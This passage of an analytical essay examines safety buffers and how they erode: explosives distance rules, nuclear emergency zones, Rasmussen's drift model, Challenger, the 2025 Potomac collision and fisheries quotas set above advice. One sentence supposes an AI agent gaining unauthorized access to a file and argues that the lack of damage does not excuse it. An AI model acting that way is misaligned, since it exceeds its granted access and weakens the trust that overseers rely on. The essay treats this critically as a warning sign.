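One possible remedy is the *lateral offset*, in which pilots deliberately fly to one side of the centre line. If every pilot flies one mile to the right, aircraft travelling in opposite directions pass two miles apart. Aircraft travelling the same way gain nothing from a shared offset, so they would need to choose different ones. Offsets restore the sideways spread without making navigation less accurate. Amai and Nagaoka suggest that offsets may be useful, but warn that planners should check for extra workload and new operational errors. Operational errors already made up more than half of the risk in their estimate.

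## Exclusion zones around explosives and nuclear reactors

Regulators set fixed distances on the ground to keep people away from explosives stores and nuclear reactors because houses, unlike aircraft, can't be moved quickly when they are too close. They based the distances for explosives on records of past explosions. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for that, so they based the distances for reactors on calculated radiation doses and a good deal of judgement.

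### Distances from accident records

In 1909 the American railroad industry asked explosives manufacturers how far apart explosives and people should be. A group of manufacturers studied more than 200 accidental explosions from nearly fifty years of making, moving and storing explosives. The largest involved about a million pounds. Their American Table of Distances of December 1910 listed a minimum distance for each quantity of explosive. A 1991 revision of the table is still in the regulations of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF).

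ATF requires a store of 275,000 to 300,000 pounds of explosives to be at least 2,275 feet from the nearest inhabited building. The minimum is 1,380 feet from a quiet public road and 770 feet from another explosives store. If an earth bank or similar barricade screens the store, those two distances halve to 690 and 385 feet. A road can be nearer than a house for the same risk to any one person because people spend less time there.

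These records are more informative than the ones behind building codes, because a single explosion damages houses at many distances and investigators can see where the damage stops. But according to *Planning for the Unexpected* (2011), the British and American tables both rest on a compilation of accidents from the early twentieth century, and changes in explosives processes and building methods have made much of it less relevant.

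### The cube-root law

Modern quantity-distance rules mostly use one formula:

$$D = K \times W^{1/3}.$$

In the formula $D = KW^{1/3}$, $D$ is the required distance, $W$ is the weight of explosive, and $K$ is a constant that depends on what the rule protects. The cube root comes from the Hopkinson-Cranz scaling law. If every length in an explosion doubles, including the charge's dimensions and the distance to the nearest house, the charge weighs eight times as much but the peak pressure at the house stays the same. Choosing $K$ therefore sets the peak pressure, and so roughly the damage, that the rule accepts at the required distance.

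If $K$ is 40, with distance in feet and weight in pounds, a store of 1,000 pounds needs a distance of $40 \times 10 = 400$ feet. A store of 8,000 pounds needs $40 \times 20 = 800$ feet, so eight times the explosive requires twice the distance. The table shows the expected damage to an ordinary, unstrengthened building at several values of $K$.

| $K$ | Distance from 1,000 lb | Distance from 8,000 lb | Peak pressure (psi) | Damage to an ordinary building |
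|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 ft | 180 ft | 12 | Close to total destruction |
| 18 | 180 ft | 360 ft | 3.6 | Half its replacement cost or more |
| 24 | 240 ft | 480 ft | 2.3 | About 20% of its replacement cost |
| 40 | 400 ft | 800 ft | 1.2 | About 5% of its replacement cost |

US Army tables use a $K$ of about 40 for houses and 24 for public roads. If the limit is the point where a house would lose half its value, the buffer around the smaller store runs from 180 to 400 feet. A house at the outer edge would probably lose its windows, and flying glass might injure the people inside.

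Authorities use different constants. The ATF distance of 2,275 feet for 300,000 pounds corresponds to a $K$ of 34. vCalc's *Blast Scaling Constant of Proportionality(Z)* lists metric constants of 14.8 for public roads, 22.2 for inhabited buildings and 44.4 for vulnerable buildings. The constant for inhabited buildings is about 56 in feet and pounds. A house near 1,000 pounds of explosive would have to be 340 feet away with a constant of 34 and 560 feet away with a constant of 56, so the larger circle covers 2.7 times as much land. The cube root comes from physics, but the choice of constant also depends on a judgment about how much damage, such as broken windows, is acceptable.

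The formula does not include the probability of an explosion, so a careful operator must keep the same distance as a careless one. It has no equivalent of aviation's target level of safety. It assumes that everything in the store explodes at once. Under the American table, two stores that are too close together count as one, because the first might set off the second. Two stores of 1,000 pounds each would need to be 504 feet from the nearest house instead of 400.

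The circular shape of an exclusion zone is also an assumption. Some propellants burn fiercely without detonating, and the fire can shoot out through a building's vents. A circle may then be too small in the direction of the vents and much too large behind a solid wall.

### Ten miles around a reactor

Thousands of people may live in the emergency planning zone around a nuclear reactor, and state and local authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate them. (The operator controls a separate, much smaller exclusion area.) When a plant declares a General Emergency, the highest US alert level, authorities act at once inside the zone, usually before anyone has measured a release. The buffer therefore combines distance with a rehearsed response.

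The zone originated when state officials asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to name the most severe accident they should plan for, according to a 1979 NRC policy statement. A task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency replied with *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), usually known as NUREG-0396. The task force considered a range of accidents and chose the same distances for all of them, about 10 miles for exposure to the radioactive plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. An NRC document describes these distances as the task force's judgement and adds that officials could decide what to do further out as an accident developed.

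The NRC gave four main reasons for the 10-mile zone. In the accidents that a plant's safety systems are designed to handle, doses outside the zone would stay below the federal guide levels for protective action. The same would be true of most accidents that melt the reactor core. In the worst core melts, immediately life-threatening doses would generally not occur outside the zone. Finally, detailed plans within 10 miles would give authorities a substantial base from which to expand their response.

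The third reason is weaker than the first two because, in the worst accidents, someone 12 miles away could receive a dose that calls for evacuation without being in immediate danger of death. The task force accepted this partly because of the fourth reason, which is that officials with buses, sirens and trained staff inside the zone could extend their efforts beyond it.

### Scaling the zone to the dose

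The 10-mile figure was meant for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Smaller reactors contain less radioactive material, and developers of new designs argue that any release would also be slower. In 1993 the NRC's commissioners thought it too early to decide on emergency planning for advanced reactors. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) gave small and non-water-cooled reactors an alternative to the fixed distance.

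Under this rule, which took effect in December 2023, the zone is the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours and prompt, predetermined protective measures are necessary. One rem, or 10 millisieverts, is roughly three years of natural background radiation. The calculation accounts for how likely each accident is, what it would release and when, and the weather. If no land beyond the site fence meets both conditions, the zone ends at the fence.

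A simple model shows how quickly a zone can shrink. Suppose the dose is proportional to the release and falls with distance to the power 1.5. The distance $D$ at which the dose reaches 1 rem then depends on the release $Q$ as

$$D \propto Q^{2/3}.$$

If a large reactor's release gives a dose of 1 rem at 10 miles, a tenth of that release gives the same dose at 2.2 miles, and a hundredth gives it at about half a mile. Real calculations are far more detailed, but errors in the assumed release affect them in the same way. In this model, underestimating the release tenfold means the zone's edge should be 4.6 times farther out. Under the cube-root law for explosives, the same error in weight means the edge should be only 2.2 times farther out.

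### US rules in 2026

Large American reactors still have 10-mile zones. On 1 July 2026, in response to a presidential order to revise all its regulations, the NRC published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, under which zones would generally extend between 2 and 10 miles. Reactors of less than 300 megawatts of thermal power, about a tenth of a large plant's output, could have a zone that ends at the site boundary. Any plant could ask for a case-by-case decision. The rule would also remove the 50-mile zone for food and water, although emergency plans would still have to cover contaminated food.

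An existing plant could also apply to shrink its zone if the relevant state, local and tribal authorities agreed first. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October the NRC completed a different rule, on the use of government test data. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order, so the July proposal was still pending then.

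### Arguments over smaller zones

The NRC argues that decades of research have shown the 1978 analysis to be conservative about severe accidents. It also points out that evacuation carries its own risks, so an automatic evacuation may do more harm than the radiation it avoids. Officials could still extend the response beyond a smaller zone during an accident. NEI, the industry's trade association, argues in *NRC Vote Demonstrates Innovative Approach to Regulating Advanced Nuclear Technologies* that zones should match the smaller cores and simpler designs of advanced reactors.

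The NRC also cites international standards, which recommend a precautionary zone of 3 to 5 kilometres around large reactors. This comparison is incomplete because the same standards call for a second, larger zone in which authorities prepare to take urgent action, and the American 10-mile zone serves the purposes of both.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed the 2023 rule. In *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History* (2023), he argued that the remedy for badly executed evacuations is better planning, which costs relatively little. He also said that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had raised concerns about the rule. The campaign group NIRS points to the 2011 Fukushima accident, when the US government advised its citizens to leave an area within 50 miles of the plant, although its rules for a similar accident at home provided for 10 miles.

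Fukushima is better evidence for keeping a base from which to expand the emergency response than for making every zone 50 miles wide, because the 1978 task force already expected officials to go beyond 10 miles in a bad enough accident. If a zone ends at the site's fence, the NRC no longer requires FEMA's findings on whether the plans for the surrounding area are adequate. The NRC argues that ordinary local emergency services already cover sites such as research reactors, where the risk is manageable. That is reasonable for a reactor that can release very little radioactive material, but the small release is only a prediction when a new design has no operating record.

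The uncertainty in such predictions can exceed the size of the zone. According to the NRC, calculated distances for doses below 25 rem can vary by kilometres. Suppose a model puts the 1-rem distance at 1 kilometre and is typically wrong by a factor of two. The formula that fisheries scientists use for their precautionary level would set the edge at

$$1 \text{ km} \times \exp(1.645 \times \ln 2) \approx 3.1 \text{ km}$$

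to leave a 5 per cent chance that the true distance is greater. The NRC draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty, which is that nobody should apply the dose figure strictly at a boundary. Its draft guidance does ask applicants to allow for uncertainty in case-by-case calculations. But a reactor below 300 megawatts could have its zone end at the fence without an extensive analysis of its own.

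Both sides are therefore arguing largely about which accident the model should assume. Assuming a severe accident produces a larger zone that may cause needless evacuations, while assuming a mild one can leave people outside the zone with no plan. A developer who calculates a safety buffer for an AI system from one imagined attack would also have to choose how severe an attack to assume, and a precise calculation would not make that attack more realistic.

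### Building up to the line

A fixed distance also becomes harder to increase as people build on the land beyond it. The American table applies to whoever stores the explosives, and a neighbour may be free to build closer unless the operator owns the land or local planners intervene. Because the required distance depends on the cube root of the weight, halving the distance cuts the permitted weight to an eighth. If a store holding 1,000 pounds needs 400 feet and someone builds a house 200 feet away, the store can then hold only 125 pounds.

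New evidence can have the same effect. Suppose it leads regulators to raise $K$ from 34 to 40. A store surrounded by open fields can widen its exclusion zone, but one with houses along the old edge must cut its stock by 39 per cent, since $(34/40)^3$ is about 0.61, unless somebody buys the houses. Owners and residents who relied on the old distance then have a reason to oppose the new one, however good the evidence.

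People can build on both sides of a reactor zone's boundary, but widening the zone still becomes harder as the population grows. Extending the radius from 10 miles to 20 adds about 940 square miles. At 100 people per square mile, authorities would have to plan for another 94,000 people; at 300, for more than 280,000. They would need more shelters and evacuation routes, and probably the cooperation of several more counties. Similarly, if thousands of businesses come to depend on an AI model just below a capability threshold, lowering that threshold would disrupt all of them.

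The 2026 proposal could make it harder to widen a zone later. The NRC would keep its preference for sparsely populated sites, but an applicant could build in a population centre of more than about 25,000 residents by showing that the benefits to society justify the added risk. Operators would no longer have to estimate population changes between the ten-yearly censuses or update their evacuation time estimates when growth passes a set level. The NRC says that few plants reached that level and that the census-year studies already test the effect of growth.

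That may be enough around an established rural plant. Mistakes would be much harder to correct around a small city reactor whose zone ends at its fence. If the reactor's accident model later proved too optimistic, the authorities would have to plan an evacuation through streets that were already crowded when it opened. Lyman warned in 2023 that a timely evacuation might be impossible in such places.

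## How everyday pressure carries operators into the buffer

Pilots, engineers and ship crews often end up working inside a buffer, usually without anyone deciding that they should. The best-known explanation comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who spent decades studying industrial accidents.

### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as moving around inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business; beyond the second, the workload is more than the staff will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. The third boundary is therefore a limit. People believe it is somewhat closer than it is, and the gap between the perceived boundary and the real one, which Rasmussen calls the error margin, is a buffer.

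Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Written procedures never cover every circumstance, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. They tend to stick with those that save money or effort. These move operations away from bankruptcy and overload, and therefore towards the third boundary.

The drift is hard to notice because hazardous systems usually have several defences, and a breach of one has no visible effect. Suppose a chemical tank has an alarm, an automatic valve and an hourly inspection. An operator skips the inspection on a busy night, and a manager in another department postpones the valve's yearly test. Nothing happens either time, but each relied on a defence that the other had weakened. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Different people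 had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and schedules, and none could see how the decisions combined.

If the model is right, work will drift towards the limit unless something continually counteracts the drift. Eventually an ordinary slip will cause an accident, and preventing that slip would only have postponed it. Widening the margin will probably not help for long, because people adapt to the extra room, and safety campaigns work only while they last. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He suggests this may be safer than a very wide margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure.

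The model has had little direct testing. Rasmussen's main evidence was a set of court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which cannot show how many organizations faced the same pressure and stayed safe. He gave no unit for the distance to the boundary or the strength of the pressures, so nobody can use the model to calculate when an accident will happen. It is also too easy to confirm, because people can interpret an accident as drift and a clean record as successful resistance to drift. A proper test would measure working practices over many years, in organizations that had accidents and in similar ones that did not.

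### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had already eroded O-rings on earlier flights. In judging whether Challenger was safe to launch, officials considered a flight on which the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut one full radius deep, they claimed "a safety factor of three".

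In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the shuttle's O-ring to a beam in a new bridge. If the beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed. The bridge is still standing, but it does not have a safety factor of three.

The booster's designers had intended no erosion, so any erosion meant that the joint was doing something they did not understand. If erosion reached a third of the radius on one flight, it could still go deeper on the next. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to fit it were twice the value it gave. When the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two thirds was quite possible, which would cut the supposed safety factor from 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain.

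A company could make the same mistake by dismissing an AI agent's unauthorized access to a file because it did no damage. The constraint had already failed, and the lack of damage is little evidence of what the agent will do next time.

Like the clean record of a group of bridges, the Shuttle's record of safe returns was weak evidence. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful Shuttle flights. If the engineers were right, the chance of all 24 succeeding was still 79 per cent ($0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$). The eroded seals were much more informative, because near failures should be very rare in a system that fails once in 100,000 flights.

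Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the Shuttle's main engines. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied this rule to separate components. Inspectors then found cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of two would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Defenders of that limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, since half of that time is 1,900 seconds, which is above the limit. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some also argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, so no engine had failed yet.

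### How deviance became normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the concept of *normalization of deviance* to explain why the people involved did not see themselves as taking reckless risks. A flight with O-ring damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They attributed unusually severe damage to circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed predictable and therefore acceptable.

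One of the fixes was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that cost had been the main concern of the board that chose the booster's manufacturer. The winning company had come last of four for design, development and verification.

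In Vaughan's account, few people broke rules or hid bad news. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each review tended to confirm the previous judgement. Staff who had followed every procedure believed they had done everything possible for safety.

Feynman and Vaughan agree about much of what happened but suggest different remedies. Feynman stresses bad reasoning, which clearer thinking might correct. Vaughan thinks sensible people in the same organization would probably have made the same mistake. After Challenger, NASA replaced the responsible managers, recorded anomalies more carefully and let engineers take part in every stage of launch reviews. In 2003 it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of foam that struck it during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and managers had grown used to it.

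This repetition supports Vaughan's view. The Columbia accident investigators reached similar conclusions, but Vaughan worked on their staff, so their agreement does not independently confirm her view. Budget cuts had also undone some of the reforms, so it is hard to tell whether those reforms would have worked.

### Fishing along the border

The pressure towards a boundary is easier to measure in fishing, because satellites can track the boats. In *Effort Distribution and Catch Patterns Adjacent to Temperate MPAs*, Steven Murawski and colleagues (2005) studied trawlers near marine protected areas (MPAs) off the northeastern United States. About a tenth of the trawling effort aimed at bottom-dwelling fish was within 1 kilometre of a closed area's border, and about a quarter was within 5 kilometres. Trawlers earned roughly twice as much per hour within 4 kilometres of the border as they did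 farther away, although their catches there varied more. Fishing close to the border in this way is known as *fishing the line*.

As Rasmussen's model would suggest, boats gathered right up against the boundary of the closed area, where the reward was greatest. But this practice, called fishing the line, is legal because the boats stay outside the closed area. The boundary was a line on a chart, and satellite tracking made it possible to catch boats that crossed it.

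Fishing along a reserve's border can weaken its protection even if every boat obeys the rules, because fish cross the border freely. Suppose a square reserve is 10 kilometres wide and each fish roams up to 1 kilometre from its home. Only fish whose homes are in the central 8-by-8-kilometre square, which is 64 per cent of the reserve, are completely safe from boats outside. In a reserve 3 kilometres wide, that safe area is only 11 per cent of the total. A manager who ignores fishing along the border could therefore plan a small reserve that protects far too little.

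### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted path with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the river. Army standards allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude, so a pilot could close the whole gap and still meet the standard.

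Controllers normally had to keep jets and helicopters at least 1.5 miles apart sideways or 500 feet apart vertically. They could waive this minimum if one pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to avoid it. This practice, called *visual separation*, has no minimum distance, so it replaces a fixed buffer with the pilot's judgement.

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airlines and other commercial operators made 944,179 flights to or from the airport. Over the same period, an aeroplane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these cases, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. All these encounters were closer than the normal minimum, but many were probably legal under visual separation, though the radar data do not show when it applied.

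Visual separation kept traffic moving, and people gradually became less careful about it. An army instructor admitted to sometimes reporting an aircraft in sight before seeing it, if it was far away and posed no immediate threat. In November 2024 inspectors heard a controller tell arriving jets that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had said so. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the frequent success of visual separation could make it harder for controllers to notice when something was going wrong. Automatic conflict alerts had also become much less effective. Estimates cited by the NTSB suggest that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisances.

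On the night of the collision the jet was circling to a different runway, but poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing the word "circling". Their instructor reported the jet in sight without positively identifying it. Shortly before impact the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked part of the message. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter route's maximum altitude. Rasmussen expected ordinary slips like these to cause an accident once the other defences had weakened.

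The authorities had received warnings. After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the helicopter route away from the approach to runway 33. Later they asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft eventually collided. The FAA declined because its charting rules allowed that term only for movements on the ground. An automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers did not classify any of them as a near mid-air collision.

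A common safety measure, the rate of urgent collision-avoidance instructions to pilots, left out many of the most dangerous encounters at the airport. The cockpit system does not issue these instructions close to the ground, which is where jets approaching runway 33 passed above the helicopters. By this measure, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally.

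The NTSB concluded that operating practices had drifted. Habits such as early sighting reports support this conclusion, but the counts of close encounters are totals and averages, so they do not show whether encounters became more frequent. Drift also did not create all of the danger. The layout of the helicopter routes had changed little since 1986, so much of the problem may have come from a buffer that was too small from the start.

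### Bridges and the thirty-year pattern

Designers can also move towards a limit, over decades and without breaking any rule. *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker, 1977) examines the failures of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Engineers had taken designs that worked and made them longer, lighter or more slender. Eventually an effect that had hardly mattered in earlier bridges became large enough to destroy one.

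The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had girders 8 feet deep along a main span of 2,800 feet, a depth-to-span ratio of 1 to 350. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years earlier, had a ratio of 1 to 168. The Tacoma deck had a safety factor against heavy traffic, but this did not protect it from wind. The deck was so flexible that it twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

The four accidents came 32, 28 and 33 years apart. Two box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970, extending the pattern. One explanation is that each generation of engineers inherits a successful design but forgets the doubts of the people who first used it. The engineer Henry Petroski later suggested another major failure might come around 2000.

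The regular spacing is much less convincing than the explanation. Researchers chose the accidents in hindsight, and the list omits some that would break the pattern, such as the Ashtabula bridge disaster in Ohio in 1876 and the collapse of the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia in 1967. London's Millennium Bridge swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000, but it did not collapse. A fair test would also include types of bridge that engineers made longer and lighter without a disaster.

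### Do people always use up a buffer?

Rasmussen wrote that adaptation would "very likely compensate" for a wider margin, which is weaker than saying it always does. He also did not say how much of the margin people would use up. If an airport adds 500 feet of separation but pilots and controllers use up 300, aircraft are still 200 feet farther apart than before.

Some buffers, such as the aircraft safety factor of 1.5, have lasted. An aircraft that enters that buffer must be inspected, even if it lands safely. A buffer can also shrink without drift, as when aviation authorities halved the vertical separation between aircraft at high altitude after years of study.

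NASA did not come to treat every warning as normal. Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Feynman criticised the engine rules but found that engineers paid close attention to serious failures and tried to correct them quickly. Of the 16 serious engine problems he counted, 13 appeared in the first 125,000 seconds of operation and three in the next 125,000. Some of this improvement is normal for a new machine, but it is the opposite of a steady drift towards failure. NASA was much worse at handling ambiguous problems that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate.

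According to the Washington investigation, many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had triggered collision-avoidance instructions in passing jets. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures to make such encounters less likely. This is only one case, and the NTSB does not say how many encounters the change prevented. But the case suggests that some operators come too close because nobody tells them, and that they will use less of the buffer once they know.

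Reporting systems work only if people recognize an incursion and somebody has the authority to act on it. The army brigade whose helicopter crashed had received no hazard reports from its pilots in the previous year, although FAA data showed that about half of the helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Investigators could then track changes over time and compare airports, and so test Rasmussen's model on places that have not had an accident.

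## How limits are moved and measurements gamed

People who drift move closer to a fixed limit. Those who have already reached it can still gain room if governments set quotas above the scientific advice, scientists re-estimate the limit, or managers reclassify incidents that count as crossing it. Overriding the advice is the easiest of these to measure because it leaves a public record.

### Quotas above the advice

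ICES advises on catches in European fisheries, but ministers set the quotas. *Landing the blame* (Griffin Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) found that European Union ministers set catch limits about 20 per cent above the advice on average between 2001 and 2015.

Northeast Atlantic mackerel is a worse case. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), catches have exceeded the advice every year since 2010, by an average of 39 per cent, though the excess has varied widely from year to year.

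| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | up to 572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
| 2014 | up to 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |

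Mackerel swim through the waters of several countries, which have never all agreed on how to share them. Each country declares its own quota, and the quotas add up to more than scientists advise. A country that cut its quota alone would mostly leave more fish for the others. Herring and blue whiting, which are also shared, have the same problem. *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, from the MSC, which certifies sustainable fisheries, puts the excess catch of all three stocks over eight years at more than 5.8 million tonnes.

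### The mackerel quota for 2026

In September 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below its limit of 3.07 million. The standard harvest control rule would have closed the fishery. ICES instead advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent less than it had advised for 2025. It calculated that this catch would give the stock an even chance of being back above the limit in 2027.

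In December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 72 per cent above the advice. They did not invent this number. It appears among the options in the ICES advice, and it comes from the sloping part of the harvest control rule:

$$F = 0.191 \times \frac{2.74}{4.12} \approx 0.127.$$

Here 0.191 is the full fishing rate and 4.12 million tonnes is the level at which cuts begin. ICES uses this slope only above the limit, but the four governments also applied it below the limit.

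| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below its limit in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 (the advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 (the four-party quota) | 57% |
| 755,143 (the same as in 2025) | 79% |

The ministers have a reasonable defence on these figures. Their quota carried a risk seven percentage points higher than the advised catch, and the risk would have been 39 per cent even with no fishing. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) describes the deal as a measurable reduction in fishing pressure and a step towards an agreement among all six parties.

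Industry representatives attacked the advice itself. In The Skipper's *Scottish Mackerel Fishermen & Processors Slam Catch Advice For 2026*, they complained of "absurdly cautious assumptions" and an arbitrary choice of years for estimating recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock. They identified a real weakness, since ICES acknowledges that fish aged two and three make up more than 40 per cent of its forecast for 2027 and that their numbers rest on assumptions about recruitment. But ICES was following its guidelines for stocks below the limit when it chose 2017 to 2025, a period of low recruitment.

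The quota did not hold in any case. The UK Government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* gives the four parties shares that add up to 79.45 per cent of the 299,010 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that Russia, which was not a party, set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or about 22.5 per cent. Together they had claimed about 102 per cent of the total, not counting any catch by the EU or Greenland. The EU based its provisional quota on the ICES advice, and its fishing industry angrily criticised the four-party deal in Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025).

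In September 2026 Norway's marine research institute expected the year's total mackerel catch to be around 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised amount. The institute's scientist responsible for mackerel still called this a sharp cut, since it was about half the 2025 catch (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). The spawning stock had risen to 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit, and ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Even if governments follow that advice, the stock has a 33 per cent chance of falling below the limit in 2028.

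The improvement in the mackerel stock does not vindicate the 2026 quota, despite a claim by Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish group of mackerel catchers and processors, reported in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026). In 2025 ICES had forecast a 2026 stock of 2.78 million tonnes with no fishing and 2.65 million with no cut, so the quota could change the figure by only about 0.13 million tonnes. The new estimate is 0.4 million tonnes above even the forecast without fishing, so most of the improvement must come from something else, such as more young fish than ICES had assumed. That supports the industry's complaint about recruitment, but the ministers could not have known it when they set the quota.

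News reports described the 2027 catch advice in opposite ways. The industry welcomed a doubling, because the figure is 102 per cent above the advice for 2026. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau* (2026) reported an 11 per cent cut, because it compared the figure with what fleets were expected to catch in 2026. A government that has overridden the advice for a year can therefore have to reduce catches to comply with the next year's advice, even if the advised catch has doubled.

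### Cod in the North Sea

ICES divides the cod of the North Sea and nearby waters into three sub-stocks, Northwestern, Viking and Southern. For 2026 it advised no catch, because the Southern sub-stock was so depleted that any catch would push it below its limit. It also calculated that fleets could take 12,280 tonnes if managers dropped precautionary considerations for the other two sub-stocks. That total was made up of 8,670 tonnes of Northwestern cod and 3,610 tonnes of Viking cod, according to the Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*, a set of agreed records from the negotiations.

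The EU, Norway and the UK agreed on 14,034 tonnes, which was 44 per cent below the 2025 quota but 14 per cent above the figure from which ICES had already removed most of the precaution. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, EU and UK strike 2026 fisheries deal with major quota cuts* quotes Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, saying the wider agreement would "contribute to sustainable management". The deal also included new and longer seasonal closures to help the cod.

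The negotiators gave a technical reason for departing from the advice. They manage cod in four quota areas that do not match the three sub-stocks, and nobody knows how much the sub-stocks mix. The difficulty is real, but it is a reason to set a smaller quota. The less anyone knows about the mixing, the harder it is to rule out that a boat meant to be catching Viking cod is catching southern cod.

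In October 2026, during talks on the 2027 quotas, the Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) listed a separate paper on this cod stock. Ministers do not always set quotas above scientific advice. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026) reports that they raised the central Baltic herring quota for 2027 by 71 per cent but kept it below the level scientists recommended.

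### The northern cod revision

Canada's northern cod, a separate stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, collapsed around 1990, and the government closed the commercial fishery in 1992. For years the limit was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, roughly 800,000 tonnes. In 2021 the stock was at about half that level, deep in what Canadian policy calls the critical zone, where catches must be as low as possible.

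In 2023 scientists at Fisheries and Oceans Canada lowered the limit to about 315,000 tonnes. This put the stock above the limit and in the "cautious zone", although the number of fish had hardly changed.

The scientific case for the change is respectable. The old assessment model started in 1983, so the 1980s were its only years with good recruitment, and the limit reflected the scientists' lack of earlier data as much as any danger point. The new model starts in 1954, and the three extra decades of data let them estimate how recruitment depends on stock size, which is how fisheries scientists prefer to set a limit.

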